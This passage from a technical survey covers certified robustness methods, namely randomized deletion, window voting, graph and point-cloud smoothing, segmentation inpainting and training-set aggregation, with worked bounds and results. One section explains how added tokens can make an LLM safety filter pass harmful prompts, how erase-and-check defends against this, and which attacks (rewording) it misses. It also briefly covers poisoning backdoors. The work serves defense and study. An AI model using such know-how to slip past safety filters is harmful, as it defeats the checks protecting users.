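Huang and colleagues' method, RS-Del, covers insertions and deletions as well as replacements. It deletes each item independently with probability p and joins the remaining items without marking the gaps. The base classifier labels many of these shortened copies, and the certificate again depends on μ, the winning class's share of the votes.

Suppose first that the attacker replaces r items. With probability p^r, the random deletion removes all r of them, and the shortened copy is then identical to the one that the same deletion would have made from the original. The other copies make up a share 1 − p^r. In the worst case, all of those voted for the winning class before the attack and none do afterwards, so its share falls to μ − (1 − p^r). With two classes, the prediction is safe if

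μ − 1 + p^r ≥ 0.5.

For p = 0.995 and r = 128, p^r is 0.526, so the attack can affect 47.4% of the copies. The winning class therefore needs a share of about 97.4%.

The same argument covers insertions. If the attacker inserts r items, random deletion removes them all with probability p^r, leaving an ordinary random deletion of the original. The winning class therefore still has probability at least μp^r. This works only because RS-Del closes the gaps left by deleted items. If it marked the gaps, the inserted items would leave extra marks after their deletion, and the copies would no longer match those of the original.

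When the attacker deletes r items, random deletion removes the same r items from a copy of the original with probability p^r. Copies that lose these items are distributed exactly like copies of the attacked version. So if a share 1 − μ of the original's votes is wrong, at most (1 − μ)/p^r of the votes can be wrong after the attack.

| Attacker's edits | Winning class's share after the attack, at least | Share needed for p = 0.995, r = 128 |
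|---|---|---|
| Replacements | μ − 1 + p^r | 97.4% |
| Insertions | μp^r | 95.0% |
| Deletions | 1 − (1 − μ)/p^r | 73.7% |

Huang and colleagues prove that no mixture of r edits gives a lower bound than r replacements. A share of 97.4% therefore certifies every sequence within an edit distance of 128, meaning at most 128 insertions, deletions and replacements in total. Unlike the pixel certificate, this bound isn't tight, because the set of sequences within a given edit distance is too complicated for the usual proof.

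### Malware and its small certificates

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on malware detection, treating each byte as an item. Their base classifier was MalConv, a convolutional network that reads the raw bytes of a program. The table gives results on Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs, where MalConv had 98.9% accuracy without the defense. The last column gives the largest r for which p^r is at least 0.5, which is the most a unanimous vote could certify.

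| Bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Median radius, bytes | Ceiling, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The median is at or just below the ceiling in every row, so a better network could hardly raise it. As with pixels, larger certificates require the defender to delete more. MalConv works with surprisingly little of each program. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, only about 1,250 bytes of a 250,000-byte program remain, yet RS-Del still certified 91% of programs against 128 edits. Deletion reduced accuracy more on VTFeed, another malware dataset, where deleting 99% of the bytes lowered it from 98.9% to 86.9%.

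Random ablation with the same deletion rate certified fewer programs at every radius, even though it covers only replacements. The two bounds are nearly equal for replacements, so the difference probably comes from the base classifier, which may label short joined-up sequences more accurately than long ones full of gaps.

A radius of 128 bytes is large compared with the patterns that simpler detectors match. Huang and colleagues ran a standard set of hand-written detection rules on VTFeed programs, and in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. But the median radius of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a program, and four of the six published attacks they tested made far more edits than RS-Del can certify. Four of the six attacks still succeeded less often against RS-Del than against plain MalConv.

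They also enlarged the certificates for malware, which matter most because an attacker wants malware to pass as harmless and has little reason to do the reverse. To do this, they labeled a program malicious even when only a small minority of its copies looked malicious. This raised the median radius for malware to as much as 582 bytes without changing the overall accuracy. By the formula, a radius that large requires a threshold of about 5% of the votes. At that threshold, a harmless program could have a certificate for at most 10 bytes.

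### Windows of bytes

A contiguous edit to a program resembles a patch on an image, and a defender can use column voting against it. Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DRSM*, pad or trim each program to 2 megabytes, cut it into n windows that don't overlap, and have MalConv label each window. If the windows are w bytes long, an edit of e bytes touches at most

H = ⌈e/w⌉ + 1

of them, and the certificate requires a lead of more than 2H votes, as it does for columns. Ties count as malware, so a lead of exactly 2H is enough for a malware label. The votes are exact and take only n passes through the network.

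The table gives certified accuracy for edits no longer than one window, which touch at most two.

| Windows | Window size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Vote needed to certify malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.2% | 12.2% | 4–0 |
| 8 | 256 KB | 97.8% | 40.9% | 6–2 |
| 12 | 171 KB | 95.9% | 46.2% | 8–4 |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.3% | 49.2% | 10–6 |
| 20 | 102 KB | 91.2% | 52.7% | 12–8 |
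| 24 | 85 KB | 90.2% | 54.0% | 14–10 |

With four windows, no harmless program can be certified, because it would need a lead of more than four votes. Going from four windows to eight barely lowers clean accuracy and more than triples certified accuracy. Adding more windows brings smaller gains and shortens the edits that the certificate covers. Even with 24 windows, over a third of the test programs get the right label by too small a margin to certify. Many programs are much shorter than 2 megabytes, so some windows probably contain only padding, and their votes carry no information about the program.

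Saha and colleagues also write that their models certify 37% to 64% of programs against a 200-kilobyte edit. The 64% figure contradicts their table, where no version exceeds 54% certified accuracy even for edits that fit in one window, and certified accuracy can't rise as edits get longer.

These edits are thousands of times longer than the ones RS-Del covers, but each must stay within one contiguous region. Sixteen single-byte changes spread over the file could reach all 16 windows. An insertion near the start is just as damaging because it shifts the later bytes across window boundaries. Saha and colleagues say their attacker can add bytes as well as modify them, but their count holds only for bytes that overwrite existing ones or are appended to the file. Huang and colleagues object that few published attacks on malware detectors change only one contiguous region.

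DRSM also resisted some attacks that its certificate doesn't cover. One attack that moves program instructions around succeeded against plain MalConv on 89.5% of the malware tested, but against DRSM on 1% to 42%, depending on the number of windows. With 16 or more windows, no attack that used full knowledge of the network succeeded on more than about 5% of the malware.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) fixes the size of the windows instead of their number, so longer programs get more votes. It offers certificates for both patches and insertions. An insertion shifts the later bytes within their windows unless its length is a multiple of the window size, so an insertion certificate needs some restriction on what the attacker inserts. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) continues the work on smoothed malware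 classifiers.

### Deletion for texts of different lengths

*CERT-ED* (2024) adapted RS-Del to text classification with more than two classes. In a comparison on word replacement, it had higher clean accuracy than RanMASK on four of five datasets and certified more possible texts around each input. *Text-CRS* (2023) instead used a separate kind of random noise for each of four ways of editing words.

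A single deletion rate does not suit texts of every length. Deleting 90% of a 500-word article leaves about 50 words, which is usually enough to identify the topic, but deleting 90% of a 20-word sentence leaves about two. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes the rate depend on the length of the text. This complicates the proof, because an attacker who adds or removes words also changes the deletion rate, so the same shortened copy can have a different probability before and after the attack. The new bound assumes that the right label's votes fall on the copies whose probability drops most. It depends only on the lengths of the original and attacked texts and on how many words they share in the same order, so the defender can check every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements without listing every possible attacked text.

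In tests on four language tasks, AdaptDel increased the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. For a text of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, an increase of 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to only roughly four or five more edits, because each additional replacement multiplies the number of possible texts by several million.

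*RobustMask* (2025) extends masking to the models that rank documents in a search engine, where an attacker may alter a few words in a document to move it up the list.

### Checking prompts with parts removed

A safety filter is a classifier that labels each prompt harmful or safe before a large language model answers it. Text added to a harmful prompt may cause the filter to label it safe. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed erase-and-check, which runs the filter on the whole prompt and on versions with up to d tokens (words or pieces of words) removed. If the filter flags any version, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

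Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt, and someone adds up to d tokens to it. One of the versions the system checks has exactly those tokens removed. That version is the original prompt, so the filter flags it. The system therefore catches harmful prompts with added text at least as often as the filter catches the same prompts without it. To measure certified accuracy, Kumar and colleagues only had to run the filter on unaltered harmful prompts. It was 92% with Llama 2, a general language model from 2023, as the filter, and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller network that they trained for the task. The 100% figure comes from 120 prompts in the same collection as the training examples, so it may not hold for other kinds of harmful request.

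A majority vote would give a much weaker guarantee. With d = 20, it could never certify against more than 10 added tokens. The limit would usually be lower, because a harmful prompt stops looking harmful once enough of it is erased, and the harmful prompts in the test averaged only 16 tokens. Erase-and-check avoids this problem because it needs only one intact version, much as certified detection for images needs only one mask that covers the patch.

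The number of versions depends on where the added text may be. The table gives this number for a 35-token prompt, including any added tokens, with up to 20 tokens removed.

| Position of the added text | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| One block anywhere | 511 |
| Scattered tokens | about 29 billion |

With DistilBERT on a data-centre GPU, checking for one block of up to 20 tokens took 0.30 seconds per prompt. Checking for scattered tokens took an average of 0.32 seconds when removing up to two tokens and 28 seconds when removing up to six. The prompts in the scattered-token test had only about 14 tokens, and longer ones would take far more time.

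Checking more shortened versions of a prompt raises the chance of a false alarm. For example, removing the last word from "How do I build a bomb shelter?" makes a safe question look harmful. With up to 20 tokens removed from the end, the Llama 2 filter wrongly flagged about 3% of safe prompts and DistilBERT about 2%. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when the added block could be anywhere in the prompt. DistilBERT did better in that case, flagging 1.7% of safe prompts, probably because Kumar and colleagues had trained it on shortened safe prompts. However, 1.7% is only two of 120 prompts, and all the safe prompts were short, uncontroversial requests written by ChatGPT. The rate could be much higher for long prompts or for legitimate questions about dangerous subjects.

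The certificate doesn't guarantee that the filter will still label a safe prompt as safe after someone adds text to it. Kumar and colleagues argue that users have no reason to get their own prompts refused, though this is less convincing when part of the prompt comes from somebody else. The certificate also doesn't cover rewording, because removing tokens from a reworded prompt wouldn't recover the original.

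Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions without the guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts, and it detected more than 90% of harmful prompts with added text, taking under 0.03 seconds per prompt. The filters they tested are now old, but the proof works for any filter, so a better one would directly raise certified accuracy.

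## Graphs, point clouds, segmentation and training data

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them, and each node usually has a list of features. In Cora-ML, a standard test dataset, the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, and 2,879 yes-or-no features describe the text of each paper. A graph neural network predicts a paper's subject from the features of that paper and of nearby papers in the graph. An attacker might change some of these features, or add or remove citations.

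### Flipping edges and features at different rates

Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and millions of possible edges, but only about 8,000 of them exist. Lee and colleagues' certificate relies on randomly replacing values, which would ruin such a graph. Flipping each possible edge with a probability of only 1% would give every node about 28 random new edges, while the average node has six real ones.

In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) randomly flip entries in the graph data using two probabilities. Each 1 (an existing edge or feature) becomes 0 with probability p₋, and each 0 becomes 1 with a much smaller probability p₊. The network labels many copies randomized this way, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

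Suppose p₋ is 60%, p₊ is 1%, and the right label has 99.9% of the votes. The attacker adds one feature, changing a 0 to a 1. Copies of the clean graph have a 0 there 99% of the time, and copies of the attacked graph only 60% of the time. The worst base classifier for the defender is right on every copy with a 0 and on 90% of the copies with a 1. After the attack, the right label still has 60% + 0.9 × 40% = 96% of the votes. If the attacker removes a feature instead, the same calculation gives 99.8%. Random ablation that keeps 20% of the entries would guarantee only 79.9% in either case.

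The next table gives the largest number of feature changes that each method could certify on Cora-ML, averaged over nodes. The attacker either only removes features or only adds them, anywhere in the graph.

| | Features removed | Features added |
|---|---|---|
| Random values, 10% flipped | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Random ablation, 20% kept | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| p₋ = 60%, p₊ = 1% | 10.0 | 3.4 |
| p₋ = 80%, p₊ = 1% | 12.7 | 4.9 |
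| p₋ = 80%, p₊ = 0 | 18.7 | 2.1 |

The last version only deletes features and has the same bounds as random deletion in text. It deletes all r added features with probability 0.8^r, which is below one half for r = 4, so no vote can certify more than three additions.

The certificate against removals is often more useful, because it covers the clean graph when someone has already added edges or features to the graph the defender receives.

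Robustness to edge changes was harder to certify than robustness to feature changes, and added edges were the hardest case, since a few new neighbours can outweigh the six that a typical node has. Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the networks they tested is really robust, especially to edge changes.

They also made the calculation much faster by grouping the noisy copies according to how many of the attacked values the noise flipped. With r attacked values, there are only r + 1 groups, however large the graph is. A similar grouping cut the calculation time for Lee and colleagues' ImageNet certificate from four days to 2.5 milliseconds, with the same certified accuracy.

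### Intercepting messages from attacked nodes

A guarantee against 19 removed features is of little use if the attacker controls a whole node and can rewrite all 2,879 of its features. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) uses how graph networks compute to certify against this stronger attack. In each layer, every node combines its own vector with messages from its neighbours, so in a two-layer network a node's label depends only on nodes at most two steps away.

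The defender makes random copies of the graph, deleting each edge with probability p_d and, with probability p_a, replacing all of a node's features with a fixed token. The attacker can set the features of ρ nodes to anything but can't change the edges. A copy counts as lost if any message from an attacked node reaches the target, the node that the network is labelling.

Suppose the attacked node is two steps from the target, with one node between them. Its message arrives only if its features survive and both edges survive. These events are independent, so

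Δ = (1 − p_a)(1 − p_d)².

Ablating the features of the node in the middle doesn't help, because that node still passes on the message. If there are j separate two-step routes, at least one of them has to survive, which gives

Δ = (1 − p_a)[1 − (1 − (1 − p_d)²)^j].

The table uses p_d = 0.31 and p_a = 0.794, a setting from the Cora-ML experiments.

| Position of the attacked node | Chance that its message arrives |
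|---|---|
| The target itself | 20.6% |
| One step away, single edge | 14.2% |
| Two steps away, one route | 9.8% |
| Two steps away, two routes | 14.9% |
| Three or more steps away | 0% |

For ρ attacked nodes, the defender takes the ρ largest of these probabilities and uses the bound Δ ≤ 1 − (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂)…(1 − Δ_ρ). As with pixels, the winning label's lead must exceed 2Δ, so a certificate is impossible once Δ reaches one half. Six attacked nodes, each two steps away by a single route, give a Δ of at most 46%. Ablating features at the same rate without deleting edges could certify against at most three attacked nodes.

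Removing edges from a graph leaves fewer routes for an attack. Scholten and colleagues removed about 8% of the edges in Cora-ML before applying the defense, which clearly improved the certificates for nodes two steps away and left clean accuracy at 80%. This assumes that the attacker acts after the removal and can't influence which edges are removed. An attacker who could add edges would create new routes, and the calculated Δ would be too low.

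The certificates stopped improving after about 2,000 copies because the ceiling on Δ limits them more than sampling error does. Those copies took 17 seconds for Cora-ML, compared with up to 25 minutes for the method with two flip probabilities.

### Adding noise to some pixels or nodes

*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) combines ablation with Gaussian noise. The attacker can change only a limited number of pixels by a limited total amount, for instance three pixels and a Euclidean distance of 0.35.

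To make each copy, the defender selects each pixel independently with probability p, adds noise to the selected pixels only, and marks them in an extra channel. If any of the r attacked pixels is left unselected, the copy contains the attacker's exact value there and counts as lost, which happens with probability Δ = 1 − p^r. In the remaining copies, all the attacked pixels have noise, so the defender can apply Cohen and colleagues' certificate to those pixels alone.

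With p = 0.85 and r = 3, Δ is 38.6%. If the right label has 99% of all votes, it has at least 98.4% of the votes in the remaining copies. It needs 81.4% of those votes after the attack to keep an overall majority. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 guarantees that share up to a distance of 0.37.

Removing the selected pixels would also give a certificate at a 99% vote share, and that certificate would hold against changes of any strength. But the network would receive only 15% of the pixels, so it would reach 99% much less often. On CIFAR-10 and Cora-ML, Scholten and colleagues found that their method gave better combinations of clean and certified accuracy than noise or ablation alone, mainly when the attacker changes few pixels or nodes by a large amount.

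### Point clouds

A point cloud represents an object as an unordered set of points on its surface, so adding a point doesn't shift the others the way adding a word to a text shifts the words after it. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) keeps k random points in each copy of the cloud and takes a vote across the copies. If the clean cloud has n points, the lead required in the vote depends on what the attacker does to r of them.

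| Attack on r points | The winner's lead must exceed | For r = 30 | Most points a unanimous vote can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify | 2[1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k)] | 42% | 86 |
| Add | C(n + r, k)/C(n, k) − 1 | 26% | 90 |
| Delete | 1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k) | 21% | about 630 |

The numbers are for the main experimental setting, which uses 10,000 copies, each keeping 16 of the 2,048 points. Modifying points is the strongest of the three attacks because it both destroys copies that voted for the right label and creates new ones that vote for a rival. Deleting points only destroys copies. Liu and colleagues prove that their general bound, which also allows mixtures of these changes, is tight for an arbitrary base classifier.

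On ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed shapes in 40 categories, the defense certified 69.7% of test objects against 30 modified points. Without the defense, a published attack of this size reduced the same kind of network, PointNet, to 0% accuracy. A defense based on Gaussian noise also certified 0%, because an attacker can move a point a long way. Against 150 deleted points, the first defense had a certified accuracy of 53.5%. DUP-Net, which discards outlying points but offers no proof, had 57.7% accuracy against one particular attack of that size, only 4.2 points higher. *PointCert* (2023) gives deterministic certificates for point clouds, which remove the small chance of error from sampling.

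### Several sensors at once

Some systems combine inputs of different kinds, such as a camera image and a depth map. A defender could put all the elements into one list and apply random ablation, but every element would then have the same chance of surviving. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, sample each input separately, keeping kᵢ of the nᵢ elements in input i. If the attacker modifies rᵢ of them, a copy is safe only if it avoids the changes in every input:

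1 − Δ = the product over all inputs of C(nᵢ − rᵢ, kᵢ)/C(nᵢ, kᵢ).

One test of ablating images and audio separately used RAVDESS, a dataset of recordings of people expressing emotions. Each recording has 108 image frames and 79,380 audio frames, and each ablated copy keeps 5 image frames and 1,000 audio frames. If the attacker modifies eight frames of each type, a copy avoids the modified image frames with probability 67.5% and the modified audio frames with probability 90.4%. The probability Δ that a copy contains any modified frame is therefore 39%. Ablating from a single list of all frames, and keeping 3,000 to match the clean accuracy of separate ablation, gives a Δ of 46%.

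MMCert certified more than 40% of recordings against this attack and the single list certified none, but the small number of copies exaggerates the difference. With 100 copies, even a unanimous vote shows only that the true share is at least 93.3% at the confidence level used. Certification with the single list requires 96.0%, so it couldn't have certified any recordings. With about 170 copies, a unanimous vote would have been enough.

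Separate sampling also lets the defender keep fewer pixels from whichever input is easier to attack. In a road-detection test with colour and depth images of equal size, Wang and colleagues kept 10,000 pixels in total. When the attacker could change more depth pixels than colour pixels, keeping 9,000 colour and 1,000 depth pixels gave better certificates than an even split.

### Segmentation and missing pixels

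Semantic segmentation assigns a label such as "road" or "person" to every pixel. A classifier can vote from one visible column because the whole image has a single label, but a segmentation network must also label the pixels outside that column. If only the copies that show a pixel voted on its label, a patch covering that pixel would control every vote. Each pixel therefore needs votes from copies in which it is hidden.

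Demasked Smoothing, introduced by Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, fills in the hidden areas of an image with an inpainting network, which reconstructs them from the visible parts. An existing segmentation network can then label the completed image without retraining, because the input again looks like a whole photograph. An alternative is to train a network on ablated images. MMCert did this for road detection, labelling every pixel from about 2% of the colour pixels, though those were scattered over the image and left no large gaps.

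The defender chooses the visible areas by dividing the image into strips as wide as the largest expected patch and assigning them in turn to five copies of the image. Each copy shows every fifth strip, so the inpainting network gets some information from across the scene. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring strips, which belong to different copies, so it can affect at most two copies (H = 2). A pixel has a certificate if all five copies agree on its label, because at least three votes for that label remain after any attack.

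Yatsura and colleagues also tried square blocks, with seven copies and H = 3 or nine copies and H = 4. Both settings use 2H + 1 copies, so the usual rule (a lead of more than 2H) requires a unanimous vote. The proof holds for any inpainting network that processes each copy separately, because an adversarial patch can then distort the reconstruction only in copies that show part of the patch.

For certified detection, the defense hides one strip of the image at a time, fills it in, and raises an alarm for any pixel whose label changes. At least one strip covers the whole patch. The system returns the original segmentation, so clean accuracy doesn't fall, but some unattacked pixels set off alarms.

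On ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes, the method certified 46% of pixel predictions for recovery against patches covering 0.5% of the image. For detection, it certified 63% against patches covering 1% of the image. Processing the 2,000 validation images took about 1.2 hours for recovery and 2 hours for detection on five data-centre GPUs, or roughly 11 and 18 seconds of GPU time per image.

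### Voting over training sets

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) defend against poisoned training data by dividing the examples into disjoint sets, training one network on each, and taking a vote of their predictions. Feature partition aggregation, described earlier, divides the features instead.

A hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example's content into a number, determines which set the example is placed in. Inserting an example therefore doesn't move the others. Training must also be deterministic, so that an unchanged set always produces the same network. One inserted or deleted example can then change only one vote.

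Suppose 100 networks label a test image, with 61 votes for "cat", 30 for "dog" and 9 for other labels. An attacker who inserts or deletes 15 training examples can at worst change the result to 46–45, so "cat" is certified against 15 such changes. A sixteenth could make "dog" win. Modifying an example counts as one deletion and one insertion, because its new content may place it in a different network's training set, so the certificate covers seven modified examples.

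On MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted examples. This requires a lead of over 1,000 votes, so each network can have trained on at most 60 of the 60,000 training images. On CIFAR-10, the number was nine, since photographs are much harder to learn from a few examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, this method with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defense.

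Bagging trains each network on a random sample of the examples, with repeats allowed. If each network draws 100 of 60,000 examples and the attacker has modified 100 of the 60,000, about 15% of the networks will draw at least one modified example. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) certified 91.1% of MNIST images against 100 modified, deleted or inserted examples. The certificate is probabilistic, but tight if the defender assumes nothing about the learning algorithm.

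*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the disjoint version by assigning each set of examples to several networks in a fixed pattern. One poisoned example can then change several votes, but the defender knows which votes each example can affect.

All these certificates treat each test image separately, as if the attacker could choose new poison for every one, but the same poisoned training set has to cause all the errors. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore calculates the largest number of predictions that a single poisoning attack can change.

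The guarantee can also cover backdoors, in which poisoned examples train the network to respond to a trigger that the attacker later adds to a test image. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this requires the trigger to fail against networks trained on clean data. Otherwise, a certificate would only guarantee that the poisoning hadn't caused the error.

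### What each certificate needs from the attack

In all these methods, some of the votes come from copies or training sets that could have arisen in the same way without the attack. The model's answers on these are the same with or without the attack, and the proof assumes the worst about the other votes. The unaffected share of the vote is large enough only if the attack leaves most of the data unchanged.

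| Data | What the defender hides or changes | What the attack must leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, individual values | Random features or edges | All but a few feature values or edges |
| Graph, whole nodes | Edges and node features | Every edge, and the features of all but a few nodes |
| Image or graph, partial noise | Exact values of selected pixels or nodes | All but a few pixels or nodes, whose total change is also limited |
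| Point cloud | Most points | All but a few points |
| Several sensors | Most elements of each input | All but a set number of elements in each input |
| Segmentation | Most of the image, then filled in | Everything outside one patch of limited size |
| Training data | Most examples, for each network | All but a few examples |

Many ordinary changes don't meet these conditions. Turning an object slightly moves all 2,048 points of its point cloud, and a dirty lens can affect every pixel of an image.
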